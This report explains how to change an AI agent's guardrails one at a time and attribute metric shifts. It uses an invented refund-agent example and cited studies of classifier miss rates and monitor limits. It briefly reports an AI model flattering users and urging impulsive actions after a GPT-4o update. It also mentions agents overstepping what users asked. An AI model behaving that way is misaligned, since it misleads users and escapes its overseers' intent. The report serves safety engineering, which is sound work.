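# Changing an AI agent's guardrails one at a time, and finding which change moved a metric

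## What agent guardrails are, and what it means to attribute a metric change

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps by calling tools such as search, code or payments. The AI developer Anthropic, in *Trustworthy agents in practice*, describes a loop in which the agent plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts, and repeats until it finishes the task or needs to check something with a person. For example, an agent asked to file the receipts from a business trip might read each photo, pick out the amount and the vendor, and submit the claim through the company's expense system. It might also submit the wrong claim, so companies that run agents put guardrails around them. A guardrail is any setting or component meant to stop an agent doing harm, such as an instruction, a permission, a classifier or an approval rule.

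Companies often tighten one of these guardrails after an incident, relax another after complaints, or replace the model when a better version comes out. They also watch metrics, such as the share of tasks the agent completes or the money lost to fraud. When a metric moves, they have to work out which change moved it and by how much. This is called attribution, and it is much harder when several changes take effect at once.

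### The settings that decide how an agent behaves

An agent's configuration is the full set of settings that decide how it behaves in use, including the model version. Writers divide it up differently. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* names three parts: the model, the tools and the instructions. Anthropic adds the environment in which the agent runs, and gives the name "harness" to the instructions and guardrails around the model. Liu (2026), in *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness*, a report from the United Nations University, uses "harness" more widely, for all the software and settings through which a model receives information, calls tools, keeps its place in a task and asks for approval. For attribution the labels matter less than a list of what a team can change:

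| Setting | What it controls | Example of a change |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The underlying model's abilities and habits | Moving from one release of a model to the next |
| System prompt | The standing instructions that the model receives in every session | Adding a rule about how long answers may be |
| Tool permissions | Which tools the agent may call, and on what terms | Allowing it to read a calendar but not to send invitations |
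| Classifier and threshold | Which messages or actions count as too risky | Lowering the score at which the classifier blocks |
| Human approval rule | Which actions wait for a person | Requiring approval for any expense over $100 |
| Memory | What the agent retains from earlier steps or sessions | Deleting old reasoning when a session has stood idle |
| Reasoning effort | How much the model works through a problem before it acts | Moving the default from high to medium |

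Most of these take minutes to change and require no retraining. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of how developers build agents, describes permissions and approval rules as a layer separate from the model, with settings for the individual user, the project and the whole organisation. One agent can therefore run under different policies in different places. Because the changes are so easy to make, teams can be tempted to skip testing. *AGENTOPS02-BP03 Implement agent behavior versioning and rollback capabilities*, part of the guidance on agents from Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, says it is a common mistake to treat a prompt change as low-risk because no code has changed. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes how its coding agent, Claude Code, got worse for some users in March and April 2026 after changes to three settings that look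 minor in the table: the default reasoning effort, the retention of earlier reasoning, and one line about length in the system prompt.

### What a guardrail does

A guardrail that detects a risky action can block it, ask a person, or only make a record.

A blocked action doesn't have to end the session. When the classifier in Claude Code blocks an action, the agent receives the refusal and an instruction to look for a safer route. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, the software stops the agent and hands over to a person, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Under an approval rule, the agent can still propose the action, but the run pauses until a person approves or rejects it. OpenAI's developer documentation gives the example of cancelling a customer's order. The record-only option is mainly for testing. AWS's *Options for handling harmful content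 detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* calls it detect mode. The guardrail reports what it found but takes no action, so a team can see what it would have blocked. Running a new guardrail this way on real traffic is called shadow mode.

An instruction in the system prompt works less directly than any of these, because it has an effect only if the model follows it. Software outside the model enforces permissions and approval rules whatever the model does.

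A typical classifier gives each message or action a score, say from 0 to 1, for how likely it is to be harmful. The team picks a threshold, and the guardrail blocks everything that scores at or above it, so lowering the threshold blocks more. Some products use strength labels instead of numbers, and a higher strength means a lower threshold. In Amazon's Bedrock service, for example, a filter set to "high" strength blocks content even when the classifier has only low confidence that it is harmful.

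### False blocks and missed harms

A guardrail can err by stopping a harmless action (a false block) or by letting a harmful one through (a missed harm). The false-block rate is a share of all harmless actions, while the missed-harm rate is a share of all harmful ones. Since harmless actions usually far outnumber harmful ones, even a tiny false-block rate can mean many annoyed users.

Lowering one of the two error rates usually raises the other, because no score threshold cleanly separates harmless actions from harmful ones. Anthropic published both rates for the Claude Code classifier, which works in two stages. The first stage, a quick filter tuned to err towards blocking, stopped 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of harmful ones. The second stage reasons at more length about the actions the first has flagged. With both stages running, false blocks fell to 0.4% and missed harms rose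 to 17%. The false-block figures come from 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's staff. The missed-harm figures come from only 52 real cases in which the agent overstepped what the user had asked for, so 17% is about nine cases, and a few more or fewer would change the rate noticeably.

The trade-off between missed dangers and false flags gets much worse on hard cases. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) tested a guard on 125 actions chosen to be adversarial or ambiguous, and found that it could catch every dangerous action only by flagging nearly everything. *Influence Is Not Authority* (2026) tested guardrails that try to detect when outside content has steered an agent's tool call. On a small set of 24 underlying cases, settings that avoided every false flag missed 75% of unauthorised actions with a Llama model and 62.5% with a Gemma model.

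A guardrail's error rates also depend on the traffic it checks. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) reports that Llama Guard 3, a widely used safety classifier from Meta, missed 15% of violations on a curated set of harmful content while blocking 9% of harmless items. On AgentDojo, a collection of attacks that hide instructions in the material an agent reads, it missed 46% at almost the same false-block rate. Its training on harmful content carried over only partly to harmful actions. A company therefore cannot assume that a vendor's error rates will apply to its own traffic.

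Reviewers also don't always agree on which actions are harmful. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, three simulated reviewers (one cautious, one pragmatic and one concerned with compliance) labelled the same 125 actions. Their agreement was 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Any count of false blocks or missed harms on such cases depends partly on who labelled them.

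### Tightening and loosening

Tightening a guardrail makes it stop or flag more actions, which should normally raise false blocks and lower missed harms. Loosening it should do the reverse. These effects are easiest to predict when a team only moves a threshold. Changing the information the classifier receives has less predictable effects. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the company, working with the testing firm Apollo Research, cut its classifier's miss rate on synthetic attacks from 12% to 7%, mainly by giving it more information about the code and systems it was protecting. The report gives no matching false-block rate, so the effect on ordinary users remains unclear.

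The same announcement describes a release that loosened one guardrail and tightened another. In August 2026 Claude Code stopped asking many of its users to approve individual actions by default and had the classifier check the actions instead. Removing human approval was a loosening on paper, but users had been approving 97% of the requests. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, people stopped a planted dangerous command 13.6% of the time, while the classifier stopped 89% of the same commands. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more requests. They were working in an artificial environment with nothing of their own at stake, which may have made them careless, and Anthropic was assessing its own product. Still, the gap is wide enough to show that the strictness of an approval rule depends on how carefully people review the requests.

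A guardrail can become tighter or looser even if nobody changes it. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, studied probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activity instead of its text. They set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then updated the model without changing the probe or threshold. In 11 of 18 tests, the false-block rate at least doubled or fell by at least half. The largest rise, from 1.01% to 15.12%, came when a version of Mistral-7B trained to follow instructions replaced the base model. The share of harmful prompts caught also rose, from about 40% to 79%. A later Mistral update made the probe looser, and the share caught fell from about 74% to 37%.

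A classifier that reads only text avoids this fault, though a new model may still give it different text to judge. The broader lesson is consistent with Liu's argument that evaluation should cover the whole system of model, tools, memory and permissions. In *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents*, a survey of 355 papers, Ge, Feng and colleagues (2026) likewise warn that changing a prompt, model or interface can alter behaviour that a team had already checked and accepted.

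### How to tell whether a change moved a metric

Attributing a metric's movement to a change means claiming that the metric would have had a different value without it. A team can't run the same day twice, once with the change and once without, so it has to find a substitute for the result it couldn't observe.

The easiest substitute is the previous week. In a before/after comparison, a team switches everyone to the new configuration and compares the metric's new value with its old one. Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter of its guidance for engineers who run large services, calls this risky because time is one of the biggest sources of change in a metric. After a Monday release, for instance, the team may be comparing a working day with a weekend, when people use the service differently. AWS's advice to match release times against movements in quality metrics has the same weakness.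 It is a good way to find a possible cause, but something else may have happened at the same hour.

A better substitute is the control, which is traffic that runs on the old configuration at the same time. The small share of traffic that gets the change first is called the canary. A weekend or holiday affects both groups, so its effect largely cancels out when they are compared. Because the canary is small, a bad configuration harms only a few users before someone notices.

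An A/B test randomly assigns users or sessions to the old or the new configuration. Apart from the change, the groups then differ only by chance, and statistical methods can estimate how large a difference chance is likely to produce. Google describes canarying as effectively a form of A/B testing, and both rely on splitting traffic. However, teams use a canary mainly to catch serious damage early, and they may choose its users for convenience, for example by starting with one region. Measuring an effect, which is the purpose of an A/B test, often takes more traffic and more time.

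If the result is bad, the team rolls the agent back to an earlier configuration. The right target is the baseline, the last configuration known to be good. AWS points out that this may not be the previous version, which the team might have shipped an hour earlier and never shown to be stable.

In A/B testing, a "guardrail metric" is one that nobody expects to improve but that must not worsen by more than a set margin, as Spotify's *Risk-Aware Product Decisions in A/B Tests with Multiple Metrics* explains. It is unrelated to an agent's guardrails. The rest of this report uses "stop threshold" to mean a metric value, fixed in advance, at which a team halts or reverses a rollout.

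### An invented example: the refund agent

Suppose an online shop uses an agent to handle refunds. The shop and its figures are invented. The agent can look up orders and pay money back. It handles 20,000 sessions a day, each with one customer and one task, and completes 82% of the tasks, or 16,400 a day. Refunds make a natural test case because a false block turns away an honest customer and a missed harm pays a fraudster. OpenAI also uses a refund agent to illustrate layers of guardrails, and names large refunds among the actions a person should oversee.

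A classifier scores every refund request from 0 to 1 for signs of abuse, and the shop's software blocks the request if the score reaches the threshold. A request that passes goes on to the agent, and a person must approve the refund if it exceeds a set limit. The shop plans three changes:

| Change | Guardrail | Now | Planned | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Blocking threshold of the abuse classifier | 0.8 | 0.6 | Tightening |
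| B | Instruction to confirm the customer's identity before any refund | None | Added | Tightening |
| C | Limit above which a person must approve a refund | $100 | $200 | Loosening |

Change A will block requests that score from 0.6 up to just under 0.8, which all get through today. Some come from people abusing the refund policy, and others from honest customers with unusual stories. Change B should stop someone who has obtained another person's order number, but genuine customers may give up at the added step. The effect of Change B also depends on how reliably the model follows the new instruction. Change C lets customers get refunds between $100 and $200 without waiting for an employee, so more of them should finish, but no human will review fraudulent claims in that range. With fewer requests to review, employees might examine the remaining ones more carefully. Loosening this guardrail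 could therefore improve safety in that respect, but the shop cannot know in advance whether it will.

A customer might ask for a $150 refund in a request that the classifier scores at 0.7. Today the request passes the classifier and waits for an employee. Under Change A alone, the classifier would block it. Under Change B alone, the customer would have to confirm their identity before the request waited for an employee. Under Change C alone, the agent would pay the refund immediately. With all three changes in force, the classifier would block the request, so neither the identity check nor the higher limit would affect it.

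## Why several changes in one release cannot be told apart

Suppose the refund shop releases all three changes at once, and task completion falls from 82% to 79%. At 20,000 sessions a day, that is 600 fewer completed tasks a day. The shop wants to undo whatever caused the fall, but it has only the two percentages, and many combinations of effects from the three changes would produce them.

For example, the lower classifier threshold (Change A) might cost 1 point of completion and the identity check (Change B) 2 points, while the higher approval limit (Change C) makes no difference. Or A might cost 4 points and B 3 points, while C adds 4. Either way, completion falls by 3 points. The table shows what would happen if the shop then withdrew part of the release, assuming for now that the effects simply add up:

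| What the shop withdraws | Completion if the effects are −1, −2 and 0 | Completion if the effects are −4, −3 and +4 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 79% | 79% |
| Change A (classifier threshold) | 80% | 83% |
| Change B (identity check) | 81% | 82% |
| Change C (approval limit) | 79% | 75% |
| All three | 82% | 82% |

If the effects are −1, −2 and 0, the shop should start with the identity check, perhaps by making it quicker. It also has little reason to keep the higher approval limit, which lets refunds through without human review and completes no extra tasks. If the effects are −4, −3 and +4, the classifier threshold lowers completion the most, and the higher limit is worth keeping because it alone would raise completion to 86%. If the shop guessed wrong and withdrew only the higher limit, completion could fall to 75%. Rolling back the whole release always restores 82%, but it might also remove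 a change that would complete 800 extra tasks a day.

### Counting the unknown effects

The effect of two changes together can differ from the sum of their separate effects, and the difference is called an interaction. Suppose Change C alone would add 4 points, because customers no longer give up while waiting for approval of refunds between $100 and $200. Suppose also that a quarter of that gain comes from requests that score between 0.6 and 0.8, which Change A blocks before the approval limit matters. With A in force, C adds only 3 points, so the interaction between A and C is −1 point.

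For three changes, the full movement from the old release to the new one is:

Movement = A + B + C + AB + AC + BC + ABC

Here A, B and C are the changes' own effects, each being the amount the metric would move if the shop made only that change to the old release. AB, AC and BC are the interactions between pairs of changes, not products. ABC is what remains after subtracting the other six terms from the total movement with all three changes in force. The formula is always exact because each interaction is defined as a remainder.

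With k changes there are 2^k − 1 such terms, so three changes have seven unknown effects, five have 31 and ten have 1,023. *Improving Covariate Balance in 2^K Factorial Designs via Rerandomization* (2015) breaks the count down into k effects of single changes, then the interactions between pairs, triples and so on. Comparing the old release with the new one gives a single equation, however many changes the release contains. Even if the shop could rule out every interaction, it would have three unknowns and one equation.

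Statistics textbooks often define these terms differently, which matters to anyone borrowing their formulas. *Factorial clinical trials in the presence and absence of plausible statistical interactions* (Walwyn, Kingkaew and colleagues, 2026) traces the usual definitions to the statistician Frank Yates in the 1930s. Yates defined the "main effect" of A as the average of its effect without B and its effect with B, and he halved the interaction. Each main effect then contains half of the interaction as defined above, so the main effects of two changes add up to the whole movement without a separate interaction term, but the number of unknowns stays the same.

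### What a randomised test of the bundle can establish

The shop could improve on its before/after comparison with an A/B test. If it assigned half its sessions to the old configuration and half to the bundle for a week, it could estimate the 3-point fall to within about 0.4 points, assuming sessions are independent. It would then have good evidence that the release, rather than an unusual week, caused the fall.

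The test still could not divide the 3 points among the changes, because every session had either all three or none. This is called confounding, which means that two or more possible causes vary together, so the data cannot separate their effects. A longer test would narrow the margin of error around −3, but both combinations in the table would fit the result as well as before. Adding a second metric, such as fraud losses, doesn't solve the problem either, because each change has its own effect on that metric. The second metric would add one equation but seven more unknowns.

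The shop can narrow the search by looking at traffic that a change does not affect. The new approval limit does not apply to refunds under $100, so a fall in completion among those refunds must come from the classifier, the identity check or the interaction between them. This does not separate the effects of those two changes or show how they affect larger refunds.

Teams that want to attribute a result to one change usually test that change alone. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) describes A/B tests, most lasting at least a week, in which both groups had the same configuration except for the model or software change being evaluated. The team declined to multiply results from successive phases into one cumulative gain, because the phases had different controls, durations and users. Separate tests can therefore show the effect of each change in its own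 setting, but not necessarily the combined effect of all the changes.

A release may also contain changes that the team didn't make. For *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?*, Lyu, Williams and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 people who build software-engineering agents. Some reported that a provider's model update had changed their agent's behaviour even though they hadn't changed their own code, prompts or tools. If such an update arrives in the same week as a new guardrail, a before/after comparison can't separate their effects.

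*Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 35 successive releases of the coding agent Qwen Code with the same underlying model. It found no statistically significant improvement in the share of 50 programming tasks solved, but later releases used nearly twice as much computation. Because the model was constant, the software around it must have caused the extra computation. Each release still bundled many software changes, so the researchers had to rely on correlations and on reading the code to connect a shift in quality with a particular change.

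### How guardrails change each other's effects

The statistician Ronald Fisher, quoted by Walwyn and colleagues, thought that modifications to any complicated machine or process "must always be considered as potentially interacting with one another". One reason to expect guardrails to interact is that they often act in sequence, as the refund shop's do.

Two guardrails may also catch the same cases. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) tested a set of fixed rules and several AI judges on 560 agent actions that a guardrail should block. Two of the judges each missed 10.5% of the actions. If their mistakes had been independent, they would both have missed the same action about 1.1% of the time, but they did so 5.2% of the time. When one of those judges was paired with the fixed rules, only 1.3% of the actions got past both.

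Yang also added a pack of rules for cloud-computing risks. On a strict count, which treats referral to a person as a miss, the pack cut the miss rate of the rules alone from 13.9% to 11.1%. But it caught nothing new in any stack that already had three judges. A team that tested the pack with only the old rules would therefore expect a fifth fewer missed harms, but would get no improvement if it already ran the judges. The actions were written for testing and no attacker adapted to the guardrails, so the exact rates may not carry over to live traffic. The overlap between judges is still a good reason not to add up improvements measured on separate guardrails.

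One change can also alter how many people encounter another. In Hosseini's *Multi-Experiment Analysis* (2026), a report on overlapping tests at LinkedIn, a change to notifications raised the share of members who entered a second notification experiment from 4% to 21%. In another case, a page redesign alone raised a conversion metric by 48.6%, and new content alone raised it by 62.3%. Together they raised it by 96.0%, less than the 110.9% sum of their separate effects. Hosseini transformed the metric before publication, so these figures show the size of the gap only roughly.

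Large interactions may be uncommon. Hosseini cites recent studies that found that most interactions between online experiments are small. In *More Is Not Always Better* (2026), Ming Liu tested all 32 combinations of five agent components, such as tools, memory and planning, on a question-answering benchmark. The components' separate effects explained about 92% of the variation in scores, and adding pairwise interactions to the model made its predictions worse.

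Changing the underlying model may be an exception. In single runs of Ming Liu's experiment, adding a self-review step to an agent with tools lowered its score by 0.072 (on a scale from 0 to 1) with a small Llama model and raised it by 0.072 with a larger one. Ten repeated runs with the small model gave a smaller loss, of 0.040. *When Agents Fail* (2026) reports that changing the harness can also reverse which model ranks best on a benchmark. If a team replaces the model and rewrites the prompt in one release, the two effects therefore may not add up.

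### Gains that hide losses

If one change helps and another hurts, a release that bundles them may show little or no movement in the metric, and the team may conclude that nothing important happened. Even a change to a single component can hide a loss if it makes the agent better at some tasks and worse at others. *From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on tasks such as issuing refunds and checked whether each agent had established the necessary facts before it acted. In one part of the test, the agent only had to judge whether to allow, block or defer a proposed action. When the researchers ran the model GLM-5.2 in a different harness, its success rate over the whole test rose from 37.7% to 41.0%, but its share of correct judgements in that part fell from 97.7% to 77.9%.

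In *Reliability of AI Agents*, for example, Zhang and Esposito (2026) studied an agent in live use that conducts video job interviews for the recruitment firm micro1. Reviewers watched recordings and scored nine aspects of each interview, including latency, speech pacing and audio quality, and the researchers combined the scores into a quality index. The reviewers also flagged critical failures, such as an interview that dropped out or had sound and picture badly out of sync.

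On 12 April 2026 the firm deployed a new model alias (the name by which its software calls the vendor's voice model), a rewritten component for selecting text-to-speech, and a large rewrite of the prompt. Zhang and Esposito compared the two batches of interviews before that date with the two after it, adjusting for how strict each reviewer was:

| Measure | Movement after the deploy |
|---|---|
| Quality index | +0.20 standard deviations |
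| Conversation structure, one of its nine parts | +0.37 standard deviations |
| Critical failures | +4.7 percentage points |
| Reviewers' overall impression | −0.43 standard deviations |

Someone who looked only at the index would have called the deploy a success. Zhang and Esposito suggest that it may have fixed old problems while introducing a new one, but they also offer another explanation. The recording system had a fault that could overwrite the first part of an interview when a candidate reconnected, so reviewers may have counted failures that the candidate never experienced. Zhang and Esposito say they cannot tell these explanations apart from the scores.

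Even if the deploy caused the extra failures, any of its three parts could be responsible, alone or in combination. The firm had no control group on the old version, and the mix of jobs shifted towards software roles that spring. Four batches are also too few for a reliable statistical test, so the researchers treat the figures as rough magnitudes. The firm could reasonably take them as a warning to investigate, but its engineers could not use them to decide whether to restore the old prompt, the old speech component or the old model.

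### OpenAI's April 2025 update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update got through the company's checks.

OpenAI often tests many small changes to a model's training separately, then combines them into one updated model and evaluates the result. This update included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One added a reward signal (a score the model is trained to raise) based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own.

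The combined model also generally did well on OpenAI's offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of test questions, and the small number of users who tried it in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but their hands-on testing did not explicitly identify sycophancy, and OpenAI's launch process had no evaluation for it. OpenAI had to weigh the testers' unease against the favourable results, and decided to launch the model.

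The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see from early use and user feedback that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt to limit the harm quickly. On Monday it began a full rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The rollback removed the whole update, including any parts that had helped.

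In its account published on 2 May, OpenAI gave an early assessment that each of the changes "may have played a part" when combined. It believed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that the user ratings had probably amplified the shift. Memory seemed to make sycophancy worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence of a broad effect. It did not estimate how much each change contributed.

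Two explanations fit that account. Each change may have made the model slightly more sycophantic, with the total effect obvious only once the changes were combined. Alternatively, changes that were harmless alone may have interacted to cause the sycophancy. The separate tests could not help decide between these explanations because they did not measure sycophancy.

This was a change to model training, where the effects of individual adjustments are harder to separate than in an agent's configuration. Training combines the effects of every adjustment in one set of model weights. OpenAI could not switch off the thumbs-up signal in the finished model. The company would have had to train another version to see how the model behaved without the signal. The refund shop, by contrast, can restore its old classifier threshold in minutes and leave the other changes in place.

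The limit of testing changes separately and then shipping them together does carry over. With three changes, separate tests can estimate each change's own effect but none of the four interactions. Subtracting the three separate effects from the bundle's measured effect gives the total of those interactions. Suppose the shop measured effects of −1, −2 and 0 points in separate tests, and the bundle then lost 5 points. Apart from measurement error, the interactions would account for the extra 2 points, but the shop would not know which changes were interacting.

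### When a bundle can be judged as a bundle

Some companies bundle changes knowingly. *Closing the Auto-Research Loop* (Wu and Hsieh, 2026) describes AI agents that propose and test improvements to search ranking at the travel company Trip.com. On past data, a model designed by people added 0.118% to the team's accuracy measure, and the agents' work added another 0.083%. The new model then entered the company's normal release process, where one online A/B test covers many changes at once. Wu and Hsieh say this makes it impossible to attribute online results to individual changes, and they claim no online gain for theirs.

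They also defend releasing several changes together, because offline tests decide which changes go forward and the online test checks the combined system that customers will use. If the company only needs to decide whether to ship that system, comparing it with the old one is enough. The comparison also includes every interaction between the changes, which a series of separate tests would miss. If the refund shop had to accept all three changes or none, and cared only about completion, it could reject the release because completion fell to 79%, without working out how much each change contributed.

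Bundling can also protect a change that needs another one to work. At Trip.com, the agents joined several short records of customer behaviour into one long sequence. With the original learning rate (the size of the steps in training), the gain over the oldest model was 0.068%, less than the human-designed version's 0.118%. After the agents lowered the learning rate, the gain rose to 0.159%. A team that judged the long sequence on its first result might have dropped it. Each figure comes from a single training run, and Wu and Hsieh did not test the lower learning rate on the human-designed version, so part of the improvement may be unrelated to the sequence.

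The defence is weaker for guardrails, because teams usually have to adjust them again after release. Suppose the refund shop's bundle had left both completion and fraud losses unchanged. The shop could reasonably ship it, but the higher approval limit might be adding fraud losses that the stricter classifier was offsetting elsewhere. If customers later complained about false blocks and the shop relaxed the classifier, fraud losses could rise well above their old level.

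## Dividing a release into single changes and recording what is running

The refund shop can avoid a bundle by releasing its three changes separately, but first it has to decide what counts as one change. A workable definition is the smallest edit that a team can switch on or off independently and that leaves the agent safe either way. The lower classifier threshold (Change A) clearly qualifies because it is one number, the shop can restore the old value without changing anything else, and the agent can run acceptably at either setting.

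The identity check (Change B) might not qualify. Suppose it relied on a new tool that sends the customer a one-time code. Without the tool, the agent could not follow the instruction to check identity, and it might refuse every refund or skip the check. The shop should therefore add the tool first and then the instruction, as two changes.

A team could divide changes almost indefinitely. For instance, the shop could lower its threshold from 0.8 to 0.7 and then to 0.6, but the extra step is worthwhile only if the shop might decide to stop at 0.7.

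### One prompt edit, several instructions

A prompt edit usually enters the version history as one item, even if it rewrites ten instructions. To attribute a change in a metric, the team should count each instruction as a separate change. The line about length that Anthropic added to Claude Code's system prompt in April 2026 set two limits: 25 words for text between tool calls, and 100 words for final responses unless the task needed more. When a later test linked the line to a 3% drop on one evaluation, Anthropic removed the whole line. That was a sensible way to stop the harm, but it left open whether either limit alone would have been harmless.

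Some instructions make sense only together, such as a rule and its exception, and a team can treat those as one change. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6* similarly advises developers who are shortening a prompt to remove one group of instructions, examples or tools at a time and repeat their evaluations after each removal.

### A new model that needs a new prompt

A model is harder to change alone, because a prompt written for one model may work poorly with another. OpenAI's *GPT-5.2 Prompting Guide* (2025) recommends switching the model first and keeping the prompt functionally identical, so that the test measures the effect of the new model. The team also explicitly sets the reasoning effort to match the old model's. It edits the prompt only if the evaluation results get worse, and reruns the evaluations after each small edit.

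OpenAI's *Upgrading to GPT-5.5* similarly recommends the "narrowest safe change set". If the upgrade would also require new tool definitions or broader code changes, developers should mark it as blocked instead of expanding it. They should also leave unchanged any older model they may have kept on purpose, for example as an evaluation baseline.

For the same model, however, OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.5* recommends starting with a fresh, minimal prompt. Old prompts often spell out every step because earlier models needed that detail, but with GPT-5.5 it can add noise or make answers mechanical, so an old prompt can make a better model look worse. But a team that replaces the model and the prompt together can't tell which one helped.

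A team can avoid this conflict by testing the new model with the old prompt without releasing that combination to customers. It runs three configurations on the same evaluation tasks: old model with old prompt, new model with old prompt, and new model with new prompt. Comparing the first two shows the model's effect under the old prompt, and comparing the last two shows the new prompt's effect on the new model. If each model works acceptably only with its own prompt, the team has to release model and prompt as one change. It should still copy the guardrail instructions word for word into the new prompt, because otherwise the refund shop might lose its identity check in what everyone thought was a model upgrade.

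Switching to some new models requires changing other settings too. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, GPT-6 Astra does not accept a reasoning effort of "none", and it can call tools only through the Responses API, the newer of two interfaces that developers use to send requests. The older GPT-5.6 accepts "low" effort and works with the Responses API. A team that runs GPT-5.6 without reasoning on the older interface could therefore make both changes on that model, one at a time, before switching models.

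### Protection first

A permission may be safe only if a new monitor checks how the agent uses it. In that case, the monitor should go first. Suppose a company wants its agent to email customers and plans a monitor to stop messages that contain private data. The monitor does no harm on its own, so it counts as one change. The permission is a second change, which the company may switch on only while the monitor is running. To undo both, the company withdraws the permission before it removes the monitor.

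The drawback of this order is that the monitor has nothing to check until the agent can write emails, so a week without alerts is little evidence of how many bad emails it would catch. The company could first let the agent draft emails without sending them, and have the monitor check the drafts.

In the refund shop, the higher approval limit (Change C) is the permission. The stricter classifier and the identity check are the protections, since they should stop some of the fraud in refunds that employees will no longer review. If the shop relies on both protections, the rule allows either of two orders out of the six possible: A, B, C or B, A, C.

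Following the rule may look bad on the shop's main metric. In one of the earlier examples, the three changes had effects of −4, −3 and +4 points on task completion. If those effects simply add up, completion moves as follows:

| Stage | Protection first (A, B, C) | Permission first (C, A, B) |
|---|---|---|
| Before the release | 82% | 82% |
| After the first change | 78% | 86% |
| After the second change | 75% | 82% |
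| After the third change | 79% | 79% |

Completion ends at 79% in either order, but putting protection first lowers it to 75% along the way, which is 1,400 fewer completed tasks a day than now. Someone who watched only completion would probably halt the rollout before Change C could recover part of the loss. Completion looks better during the rollout if permission comes first, but the newly unreviewed refunds lack full protection until the last step. Protection first is still the right rule for safety, provided the shop estimates the drop beforehand and decides whether it can accept it. If it can't, it should make the identity check quicker or choose a milder threshold rather than reverse the order, which would only hide the problem.

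The order of release also affects the measured effect of each change. Suppose again that Change C adds 4 points alone but only 3 when Change A is in force, and that Change A alone lowers the metric by 4. If the shop releases A first, the metric moves by −4 and then +3; if it releases C first, the metric moves by +4 and then −5. The total is −1 either way, but the measured effect of the second change always includes the interaction. The shop should therefore note which other settings were in force when it measured each effect.

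### What to record

AWS recommends keeping a version of every setting that shapes the agent's behaviour, including prompts, tool permissions and the thresholds at which it hands over to a person. Each version should carry a number, a description of the change, its author and a reference to its evaluation results. For attribution, a team also needs the reason for the change and the period during which users were exposed to it. The refund shop's entry for Change A might look like this:

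| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Setting and version | Abuse-classifier threshold, version 4 |
| Change | From 0.8 to 0.6 |
| Author | Head of the fraud team |
| Reason | Rise in repeat claims for undelivered parcels |
| Evaluation results | Link to the results on 2,000 past requests |
| Exposure | 5% of sessions from 09:00 on 4 May, all sessions from 09:00 on 11 May, no end date yet |
| Other settings in force | Configuration 14 |
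| Baseline to restore | Configuration 14 |

The record needs each change's end date as much as its start date. Two of the three changes that made Claude Code worse in spring 2026 overlapped from 26 March to 7 April, so a complaint from those two weeks could be about either change or both.

When an agent works for a long time, dates alone are not enough to identify which configuration a session used. Ge and colleagues describe how Anthropic updated its research agent by running the old and new versions side by side and gradually moving traffic across, so that the update didn't interrupt agents in the middle of a task. During such an overlap, two sessions running at the same time may have different configurations. The software should therefore record the configuration number in every session's log.

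That number has to identify the whole combination of settings. AWS suggests keeping prompts in its prompt-management product and permissions and thresholds in a separate store, so a team that follows this advice needs another record linking the two. Restoring Monday's prompt with Thursday's permissions could create a configuration that nobody had tested.

### Restoring the baseline

The designated baseline may be several versions older than the running configuration. Suppose Change A has run well for a week, and the shop names the resulting configuration 15 its new baseline. It then adds the identity check as configuration 16 and corrects the wording an hour later as configuration 17. If completion collapses that afternoon, the shop should restore configuration 15, because going back only to configuration 16 would leave the untested identity check in place. AWS warns that without a named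 baseline, a team has to search through old versions for a stable one during an incident.

AWS sets a target of less than five minutes to restore the baseline, whether a person or an automatic alarm starts the rollback. If it takes longer, AWS says, the procedure has too many manual steps or depends on things the team has not prepared. AWS also advises teams to rehearse the rollback every quarter, since a procedure written six months ago and never run may not work.

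The five-minute figure is a design goal, and AWS offers no incident data to support it. The refund shop handles about 70 sessions in five minutes and 20,000 in a day, so a fast rollback would expose far fewer sessions to a bad setting. But the target covers only the restoration, and a bad setting can run for days before anyone notices it. A rollback also cannot recover refunds that the agent has already paid.

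### Pinning the model and the software around it

A record is accurate only if the names in it always refer to the same things. A vendor can point a model's alias at a newer version without changing the name customers use. For example, OpenAI routes requests for "gpt-5.6" to "gpt-5.6-sol". A team can avoid unexpected changes by pinning the model, which means requesting one exact version, or snapshot.

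Zhang, Chu and Krishnan (2026), in *Toward Agentic Governance*, conclude that a repeatable measurement requires pinning the alias, the scaffolding (the software that runs the agent's loop and formats its messages and tool calls) and the system prompt, as well as the snapshot. They gave models forum posts with comments challenging those posts, and measured how often each model declined to reply. On posts from a Reddit forum about building computers, Claude declined 32% of the time when the researchers used Claude Code's default alias, which pointed to Opus 4.6, and 7% of the time when they pinned Opus 4.7.

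They attribute about 2.5 points of the 25-point gap to the snapshot, 12.5 to the scaffolding and 10 to the system prompt. This split is weak evidence because the 32% figure comes from only 40 responses and has a margin of error of about 15 points. With 40 responses per configuration, the three parts amount to roughly one, five and four responses, and the researchers say the parts are not statistically separable. The paper also describes the 32% and 7% figures as coming from the same scaffolding and default prompt, which is hard to reconcile with attributing nine-tenths of the gap to those two elements.

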